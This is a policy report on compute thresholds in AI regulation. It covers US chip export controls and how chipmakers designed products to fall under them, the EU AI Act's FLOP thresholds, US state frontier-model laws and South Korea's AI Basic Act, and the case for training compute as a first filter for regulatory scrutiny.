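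Unlike total processing performance (TPP), the EU's count of training compute isn't weighted by bit length. TPP is a fair way to compare hardware, but it doesn't reflect the time developers save by training at 8 bits instead of 16.

### Performance density and the chips that fit under the limits

Buyers can get around a limit on each chip by ordering more of a weaker one. If a company divided the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, but four of them would do the work of one H100. To prevent this, the 2023 rule added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. The smaller chips would have the same density, because their TPP and area would both be a quarter of the H100's.

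| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip is controlled if it meets the criteria in any one row. The rule was less strict for the second category. Exporters could ship those chips to China if they notified BIS first and it did not object within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

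Nvidia designed its next chips for China around these limits. The H20 peaks at 148 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. It has the same area as the H100, so its density is 2.9, just under 3.2. The smaller L2 has a TPP of 1,544, below the lowest threshold in the table. Nvidia also slowed its top gaming card to a TPP of about 4,700 and sold it in China as the RTX 4090 D.

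A chip's usefulness depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic speed. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, which helps when a trained model generates text, because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, although it fell below every threshold in the table. That summer the government began to allow sales.

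BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, also considers memory bandwidth. For exports from the United States to China and Macau, BIS now judges applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Previously, its default was to refuse them. Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's GB200, with a TPP of roughly 40,000, does not. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so chipmakers cannot qualify by designing new chips just below the limits. Other conditions include testing by an independent US laboratory and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to US customers.

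The 4,800 threshold still determines which chips need a licence, but the limit for a realistic chance of getting one is now more than four times higher. This looks like a repeat of the 1990s pattern, and the pressure behind it is at least as strong. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022.

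The list of destinations has changed more often than the metric. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced it and withdrew it on 19 November 2026. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that exports of the most advanced chips now need a licence for about 45 countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added in November because of smuggling risks. In May 2026 guidance, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

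### The cluster test in the 2023 executive order

None of these rules limits how many chips a company may put together. The executive order of October 2023 did look at whole clusters, though it only required their owners to report them. Its interim definition covered machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. Converted into hardware:

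- 10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak
- 10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500 H100s at their 8-bit peak

The order did not specify a bit length, so it left open exactly the factor of two that TPP removes.

The order's separate reporting threshold for models was 10^26 FLOP. A cluster at the threshold for clusters would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform that many operations at its maximum speed, and about a month at 40% utilisation.

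No one had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s when the order was issued. Clusters of that size are now typical, so the test would cover many more sites today, but it lapsed with the order in January 2025.

### Training across several sites

A developer could have stayed outside the definition by using two smaller data centres instead of one large one. Harned raises this objection in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* and cites research on distributed training, such as Google's DiPaCo. GAO found an earlier form of this problem with linked computers in 2000.

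Splitting a training run between sites is difficult because the chips ordinarily combine their results after every batch. DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 20 seconds per batch. Sending its 671 billion parameters once, at 16 bits each, over a single connection of 100 gigabits per second would take about 107 seconds, so two sites that exchanged this much after every batch would spend most of their time waiting. If each site instead trained its own copy for 500 batches before exchanging parameters, the transfers would add only about 1% to the running time. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. Much of the research on distributed training tries to limit this loss. Developers with very fast links between sites can avoid it. Google, for example, trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023.

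One response is to change the definition. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, kept the order's figures for speed and networking but, as Harned notes, dropped the requirement of a single data centre. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, goes further. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows it will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million TPP, totalled across all the chips involved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total also covers "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. Data centres that trained one model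 together would probably meet that description.

Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of the number needed to meet the executive order's test, but that is still enough to train a capable model slowly. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 54 days on 2,048 H800s and would have taken just under five months on 760. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about 13 months to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to complete one of 10^26.

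Another reply to the distribution objection is to count total operations instead of speed, since 10^26 FLOP is the same amount of computation at one site or at ten. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose this for companies that rent out computing power, which already bill by the chip-hour and can convert the hours into operations. A customer could still divide a run among several providers, so Egan and Heim would have providers work with one another and with the government to detect it. The distribution objection is strong against a single-site test, but it is much weaker against a total if someone can add up the operations from every site.

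### From the speed of hardware to the size of a model

A speed limit puts a minimum on how long a training run takes, but it doesn't cap the run's size. At 16 bits, 100,000 H20 chips have a combined peak of 1.48 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so they could perform 10^26 FLOP in 78 days at peak or about 195 days at 40% utilisation. A company could therefore train a model above the executive order's threshold using only chips that fell below every limit in the 2023 rule. To finish in the same time, it would need six to seven times as many H20s as H100s, and the main obstacle the limit creates is the cost of buying, powering and connecting them.

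In 2023 BIS asked for ways to stop buyers from combining chips in this way. Its example was a product in which up to 256 AI chips could communicate freely with one another but exchange no more than one gigabyte per second with anything outside. At 40% utilisation, 256 H100s would take about three years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Training methods that rarely exchange data would also weaken this limit.

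A cluster's speed also doesn't show what its owner uses it for. The same chips can train a new model, answer users' questions or choose which advertisements to show. For this reason, BIS's November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. It is harder to find out what buyers do with their hardware. GAO reported in 2002 that the United States couldn't monitor the use of many of the computers it had exported to countries such as China. Egan and Heim make the same point about AI chips, which the exporting country can't take back or control after the sale, whereas a cloud provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and can cut off access.

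The November rule moves the controls in that direction. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can now need a new authorisation if the owner starts renting enough of them to a Chinese company. The threshold is still a speed, however, so a customer just below it can train for as long as it likes, with no limit on total operations.

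## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

A limit on hardware speed does not limit the size of a training run. Other laws set thresholds for the total compute used in training, and most use either 10^25 FLOP (the European Union) or 10^26 FLOP (California, New York, Illinois and South Korea). EU law presumes that a model above the threshold is among the most capable, but the developer can try to show otherwise. In the three American states, the threshold is part of the definition of a "frontier model". The duties apply to any such model, and the developer has no procedure for arguing that its model is harmless.

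| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | Can the developer contest it? | Who can change it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: general-purpose model | 10^23 | Yes, it is only indicative | European Commission | In use |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | 10^25 | Yes | European Commission, by delegated act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Other conditions also apply | Government, by decree | In force since January 2026 |
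| California SB 53 | 10^26 | No | Legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | No | Legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | No | Legislature | Takes effect in January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | No | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | No | State agency, from 2027 | Vetoed in September 2024 |

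### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Both thresholds date from late 2023, when GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was the largest model in public use. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP came first, in the executive order of 30 October. It was about five times GPT-4's total, so it excluded every model then on the market and was aimed at the next generation. The White House published no derivation of the figure, but *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues for safety rules on the most capable models, had already used 10^26 as an example.

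EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 that December, less than half of GPT-4's total. The Commission explained at the time that this would capture GPT-4 and probably Gemini, which Google had announced the same week. The United States had instead set its threshold just above the best models of the day.

Three American states then copied the federal threshold, and their laws repeat the executive order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's. By the time the states adopted the threshold, some models had already exceeded it. When California enacted its law in September 2025, the largest known training run, Grok 4's, had used about five times that amount of compute.

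### The EU's test for a general-purpose model

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, without setting a numerical threshold. The European Commission considered it infeasible to list those tasks, so its guidelines offer an indicative test. Under this test, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The compute threshold is roughly the amount needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and one of the Act's recitals mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality.

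The Commission proposed a lower figure during its public consultation. It raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models, which academic groups and nonprofits had trained for research, were not typical of the models the Act was meant to cover.

The test can misclassify models in either direction, and the guidelines allow for this. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech passes the test but isn't general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually capable.

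Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties don't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, unless those models have systemic risk.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

Article 51 of the Act sets the higher threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations for "the cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

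The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The second condition matters more in practice because a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about three days on 100,000 H100s, so a deadline that started only at the threshold would often fall after training had ended. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then. In the notification, the provider gives the total to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated.

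A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting compute, even long after release. The Commission treats everything the provider later does to the model as part of its lifecycle, so additional reinforcement learning can push the model over the threshold.

With its notification, the provider may argue that the model does not present systemic risks. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, supported by benchmark results, or by forecasts of them if training hasn't finished. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. It won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way of managing a risk that still exists. Filing an objection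 doesn't suspend the provider's duties, which end only when the Commission accepts the objection.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It bases the decision on criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

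The threshold is a fixed number, but the legal standard behind it changes because "the most advanced models" are different models every year. The guidelines acknowledge that high-impact capabilities are not a fixed level. As the best models improve, more of the models above 10^25 will fall short of the standard, and their providers will have better grounds to object. Each provider will still have to notify the Commission and make its case.

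The Commission can close this gap by changing the number through a delegated act, a piece of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It does not appear to have changed the figure so far. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, written after the Illinois governor signed that state's law in July 2026, still gives the EU threshold as 10^25. (It describes this as the threshold for general-purpose models, which is a mistake. That figure is 10^23.)

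The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order changes, recall a model from the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

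Many companies train existing models further. The AI Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the rule of thumb is that it does if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission chose a fraction because the compute needed to modify a model depends on the model's size. Continued training usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the rule in effect compares token counts. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens, so another company would have to train it on about 4.9 trillion more before becoming a provider. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, and the Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test.

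If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. If the original model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to about 1.7 × 10^26 on its modification, while a company that doesn't know and can't estimate it has a limit 50 times lower. The big developers rarely publish their models' training compute, so a modifier has a strong reason to find a credible outside estimate.

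If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. If the original has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version does too, and the new provider takes on the full set of duties for such models, including notification.

### The executive order of 2023

Executive Order 14110 instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful models with both civilian and military uses. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The order set a separate threshold for computing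 clusters, based on their speed.

Companies that crossed the threshold only had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters and the results of their safety tests. They didn't need permission to train or release a model. They couldn't contest whether the threshold applied to them, but the Commerce Department could revise it. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring quarterly reports and keeping the threshold at 10^26 operations, but it never finalized the rule.

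President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the first released model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, which came out the following month, so the main threshold probably never applied to a released model. The biological threshold applied to at least one, the protein model ESM3. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, released it in 2024 and put its training compute at about 10^24 FLOP.

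### SB 1047 and its price test

California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill in 2024, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Before training a model, developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. They would also have needed annual audits, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

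The bill set two conditions for a newly trained model: more than 10^26 operations, and a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices. At $2.50 to $3.50 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs well over $100 million, so the cost condition would not exclude any model that met the first. It would start to matter when the price fell below $1 per 10^18 FLOP, or about $1.40 per H100-hour at 40% utilisation. Below that price, the effective compute threshold would rise as computing became cheaper. Training at 8 bits roughly halves the chip-hours, so the cost condition would start to matter sooner.

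California would have treated a company that fine-tuned a covered model as a developer of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The EU's later rule sets its threshold at a third of the original model's training compute. The two compute thresholds are nearly equal for a model just over California's main threshold of 10^26 operations. For larger models the EU's is higher, because California's was fixed.

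The bill would have allowed a state agency to reset both compute figures by regulation from 2027, while the dollar figures would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

### California SB 53

Newsom signed a narrower bill, *California SB 53* (2025), exactly a year later. It drops the price test and defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a very large weather model would fall outside the law. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

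The law has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. A company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore not a frontier developer, although the model is still a frontier model.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from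 a single incident of certain kinds. It also may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

A frontier developer has heavier duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework and review it every year. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments, and every three months it must normally send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

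The revenue test counts a company's revenue from all sources. A retailer with $1 billion in sales would count as a large frontier developer if it trained one frontier model, but a start-up that had raised billions from investors and earned little would not, even if its model were bigger. Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), records that before the bill passed, legislators raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. The analysis also gives the wrong unit for the threshold in SB 1047, describing it as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second".

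Legislators also took away the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, and the legislature decides. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria fairly well but not the third, since outsiders usually have to estimate a model's total compute.

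### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had the same two conditions as SB 1047 for a newly trained model: more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. A smaller model that developers distilled from one meeting both conditions also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. At $2.50 to $3.50 per H100-hour, $5 million buys 2 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

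The distillation test mainly extended the law to smaller models from companies that had already spent heavily on large ones. All the duties fell on "large developers", and a company became one only after spending more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have had no duties, even though its model counted as a frontier model.

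Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It replaced the law's whole text with one closely modelled on California's. A frontier model is now defined as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later training by the developer (New York State Senate, 2026). The amendment removed the price and distillation tests, as well as the rule against releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

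The dividing line between large and small developers is now $500 million in annual revenue, as in California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a test based on compute with this one and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The revenue test helps companies that spend a lot on training but earn little. Anyone who trained a model above the original threshold had by definition spent more than $100 million, and so had the full set of duties. Under the amended law, such a company has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

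New York still differs from California in a few ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and large ones must file a statement of who owns them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation. The office will also recommend updates to the law each year from 2028, but the compute figure is in the statute, so the legislature would have to change it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

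### Illinois SB 315

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, the same rule on later training and the same $500 million revenue test. Its main addition is an annual audit, in which an independent third party hired by the large frontier developer checks whether the developer is complying. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The maximum penalties match New York's.

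Lawyers disagree about when some of the Illinois law's duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the whistleblower protections. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives a date one year later for those protections, transparency reports and incident reporting. The engrossed bill, which predates final passage, supports the earlier date for the whistleblower protections. It applies the 2028 date to the published frameworks and the audits, and gives no separate start date for whistleblower protections, transparency reports or incident reports.

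As in New York, a state agency will recommend updates to the threshold beginning in 2029, but only the legislature can change it. As of 22 October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed California, New York and Illinois as the states with such laws. Companies release their models nationwide, so the three states' common definition works much like a national one.

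### Federal proposals

Congress has not enacted a training-compute threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. National Law Review reports that the bill would set a uniform national standard, with risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, and that its duties would depend on the developer's size. The report also mentions the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft from June, but gives no compute figure for either proposal.

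The Trump administration set up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" by executive order, and according to Mondaq the order contains no compute figure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. This makes the definition easy to update, but a developer can't tell from the order alone whether its next model will be covered.

A federal law could still change the practical effect of the state thresholds, because all three states allow developers to meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

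### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves its training-compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 cumulative FLOP. Developers of AI systems at or above that level must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

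The Korean decree covers a system above the compute threshold only if it also uses the most advanced technology and its risks could have broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. This puts the Korean rule between the European and American ones. A developer above 10^26 can argue that its system fails one of the other conditions, and the law contains no presumption against the developer. The government can change the threshold by amending the decree, without a vote in the National Assembly. It has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

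### One model under each law

A hypothetical company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a general-purpose language model from scratch with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it worldwide in December 2026.

The model's training compute is three times the EU threshold. The company should have notified the Commission before training began, and the duties for models with systemic risk apply from the start. The company has a reasonable case for an exemption, because the highest estimates put GPT-6 Astra's training compute at about 30 times this model's. If benchmarks show that the model is well behind the leading models, the Commission could exempt it from the systemic-risk duties. The ordinary documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models would still apply.

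The company has no duties for this model under California's SB 53, and it will have none under the New York and Illinois laws when they take effect. Its revenue doesn't matter, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. South Korea's safety duties don't apply either. The 2023 executive order would have required a report only if the model had been trained mainly on biological sequences, in which case its training compute would have been 300 times the threshold.

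If the company had distilled this model from a larger frontier model, the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have counted it as a frontier model too, since 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs at least $50 million at the prices above. The act's duties would then have applied to the company if it had spent more than $100 million in total on such models. Under the amended law, the larger model's compute is irrelevant and this model is exempt.

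Now suppose the company spends another 8 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning. The total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes the model a frontier model in all three states. Because of its revenue, the company also has to publish a safety framework, first in California and later in the other two. The extra training doesn't change the model's initial classification in the EU, but it probably weakens the case for an exemption.

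The difference between a presumption and a definition is clearest when compute is a poor guide to danger. If the original model turned out to be unusually good at helping people make biological weapons, the EU's duties would already apply, and the company would struggle to escape them. The three state laws would not cover the model until legislators changed the definition. A foundation model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that performed badly at everything could be exempted in the EU but not in the states. California's legislators warned in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

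## The case for training compute as a first filter

Any fixed compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Its main defenders accept this, but argue that the errors are tolerable if the threshold only selects models for a closer look, and that no other measure selects them as well. Heim and Koessler make the general argument. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, develop it for lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, and Erben and colleagues apply it to the EU AI Act. Lennart Heim is an author of all three works, so they are closer to one well-developed position than to three independent findings.

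### Why its defenders choose compute

The first reason is that compute tracks capability. Under scaling laws, a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as its training compute grows, and models that predict better are usually more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. People also rely on it more, so its failures affect more of them. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because each of these correlations is weak. Greater capability may also reduce some risks, since more capable models can be more accurate and harder to trick. They knew of no data that showed which effect was larger.

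Compute is also harder to game than test results. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test and lose little, but if it cuts training compute without changing its methods, it gets a worse model, which is probably also less risky. Better methods do lower the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion. That distinction is fair to developers but doesn't help a regulator much, since a capable model still ends up below the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues are more wary and expect some companies to find creative ways of accounting for their compute, or to move training to countries with looser rules.

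A compute threshold also spares universities and small companies, because they can't afford large runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million and 10^26 costs $70 million, assuming $1.80 per H100-hour. These figures look low. At that rate, $70 million buys 39 million chip-hours, so each chip would have to run at 72% of its 16-bit peak, which is plausible only if much of the training uses 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation and $2.50 to $3.50 per hour, the smaller run costs about $18 million to $25 million. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP excludes nearly all small developers, but a well-funded start-up could reach 10^25.

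The first companies to reach a given scale have also spent more than the price of the final run. Pistillo and colleagues cite a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. At Heim and Koessler's rate, a run of GPT-4's estimated size would cost about $15 million. Later entrants pay less, because the computation that a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years. At that pace, the price of a given run falls tenfold in roughly seven years, so a fixed threshold gradually stops protecting small developers.

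### What a first filter should trigger

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are light and easy to reverse, while a burdensome or final decision needs a measure closer to the actual risk. Developers who cross a compute threshold should therefore have to notify the regulator, test their models and assess the risks. The threshold can also justify some precautions before the finished model can be tested, such as protecting it against theft during training. But developers should be able to drop those precautions if later tests show they are unnecessary.

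Regulators in other fields also use simple thresholds as first filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and conducts the full study only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks. A platform with 44 million users isn't necessarily safe, but regulators can use the threshold to decide where to look first.

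On this view, most AI rules should not depend on compute. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one. Pistillo and colleagues see a looser role for compute in existing law, where a court could treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm, even if no statute specifies an amount of compute.

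In 2024, Heim and Koessler judged that the US executive order and the EU AI Act mostly used compute as they recommend. The order required little more than reports. The EU Act also requires providers to reduce systemic risks, but they thought this acceptable if the detailed codes of practice base the measures a provider must take on test results. It also helps that a provider can contest the presumption. The later American state laws don't allow this, but most of their duties concern publishing and reporting, so a developer whose large model turns out to be harmless has some unnecessary paperwork but can still release it.

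### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three things that people often call a "threshold". A compute threshold is an amount of training computation. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving a novice usable instructions for making a biological weapon, that means its developer needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a developer might be barred from releasing a model if doing so would raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

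Risk thresholds are common in older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

In principle a risk threshold is the best of the three because it concerns the harm itself. It also lets a company compare unlike dangers, so that it doesn't spend heavily on one risk while neglecting another of the same size. But nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. There is little accident history, a general-purpose model has countless uses, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability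 thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps how a capability could lead to harm and looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would pass the limit without further safeguards. Evaluators can test models for that level directly.

Training compute is used before all of this, to identify which models to test. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is large enough that the regulator is alerted and the developer must test the model. The developer finds in testing that the model can break into well-defended computer networks but is no help with pathogens. Based on these results rather than the compute figure, the developer restricts access to the hacking capability and relaxes its precautions against biological misuse.

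The usual labels blur these distinctions. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 safety framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", although it didn't define them by likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's term "systemic risk" has a similar problem, because the threshold for it is an amount of training compute, which measures neither risk nor capability.

### Other possible triggers

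Heim and Koessler rate possible triggers on the same criteria. Their ratings are first-pass judgements, not measurements. The table gives the ratings for the main candidates.

| Trigger | Follows risk | Easy to measure | Hard to circumvent | Known before training | Verifiable from outside | Follows cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
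| Training data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
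| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |

Parameters are the easiest to count, but their number can be misleading. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only a small share of its parameters on any one token. Developers can also remove parameters from a finished model, often with little loss of ability. Anyone with access to the training data can count the tokens, but there is no standard measure of their quality, and good data can make up for a smaller quantity. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the number of tokens, though it doesn't measure data quality either.

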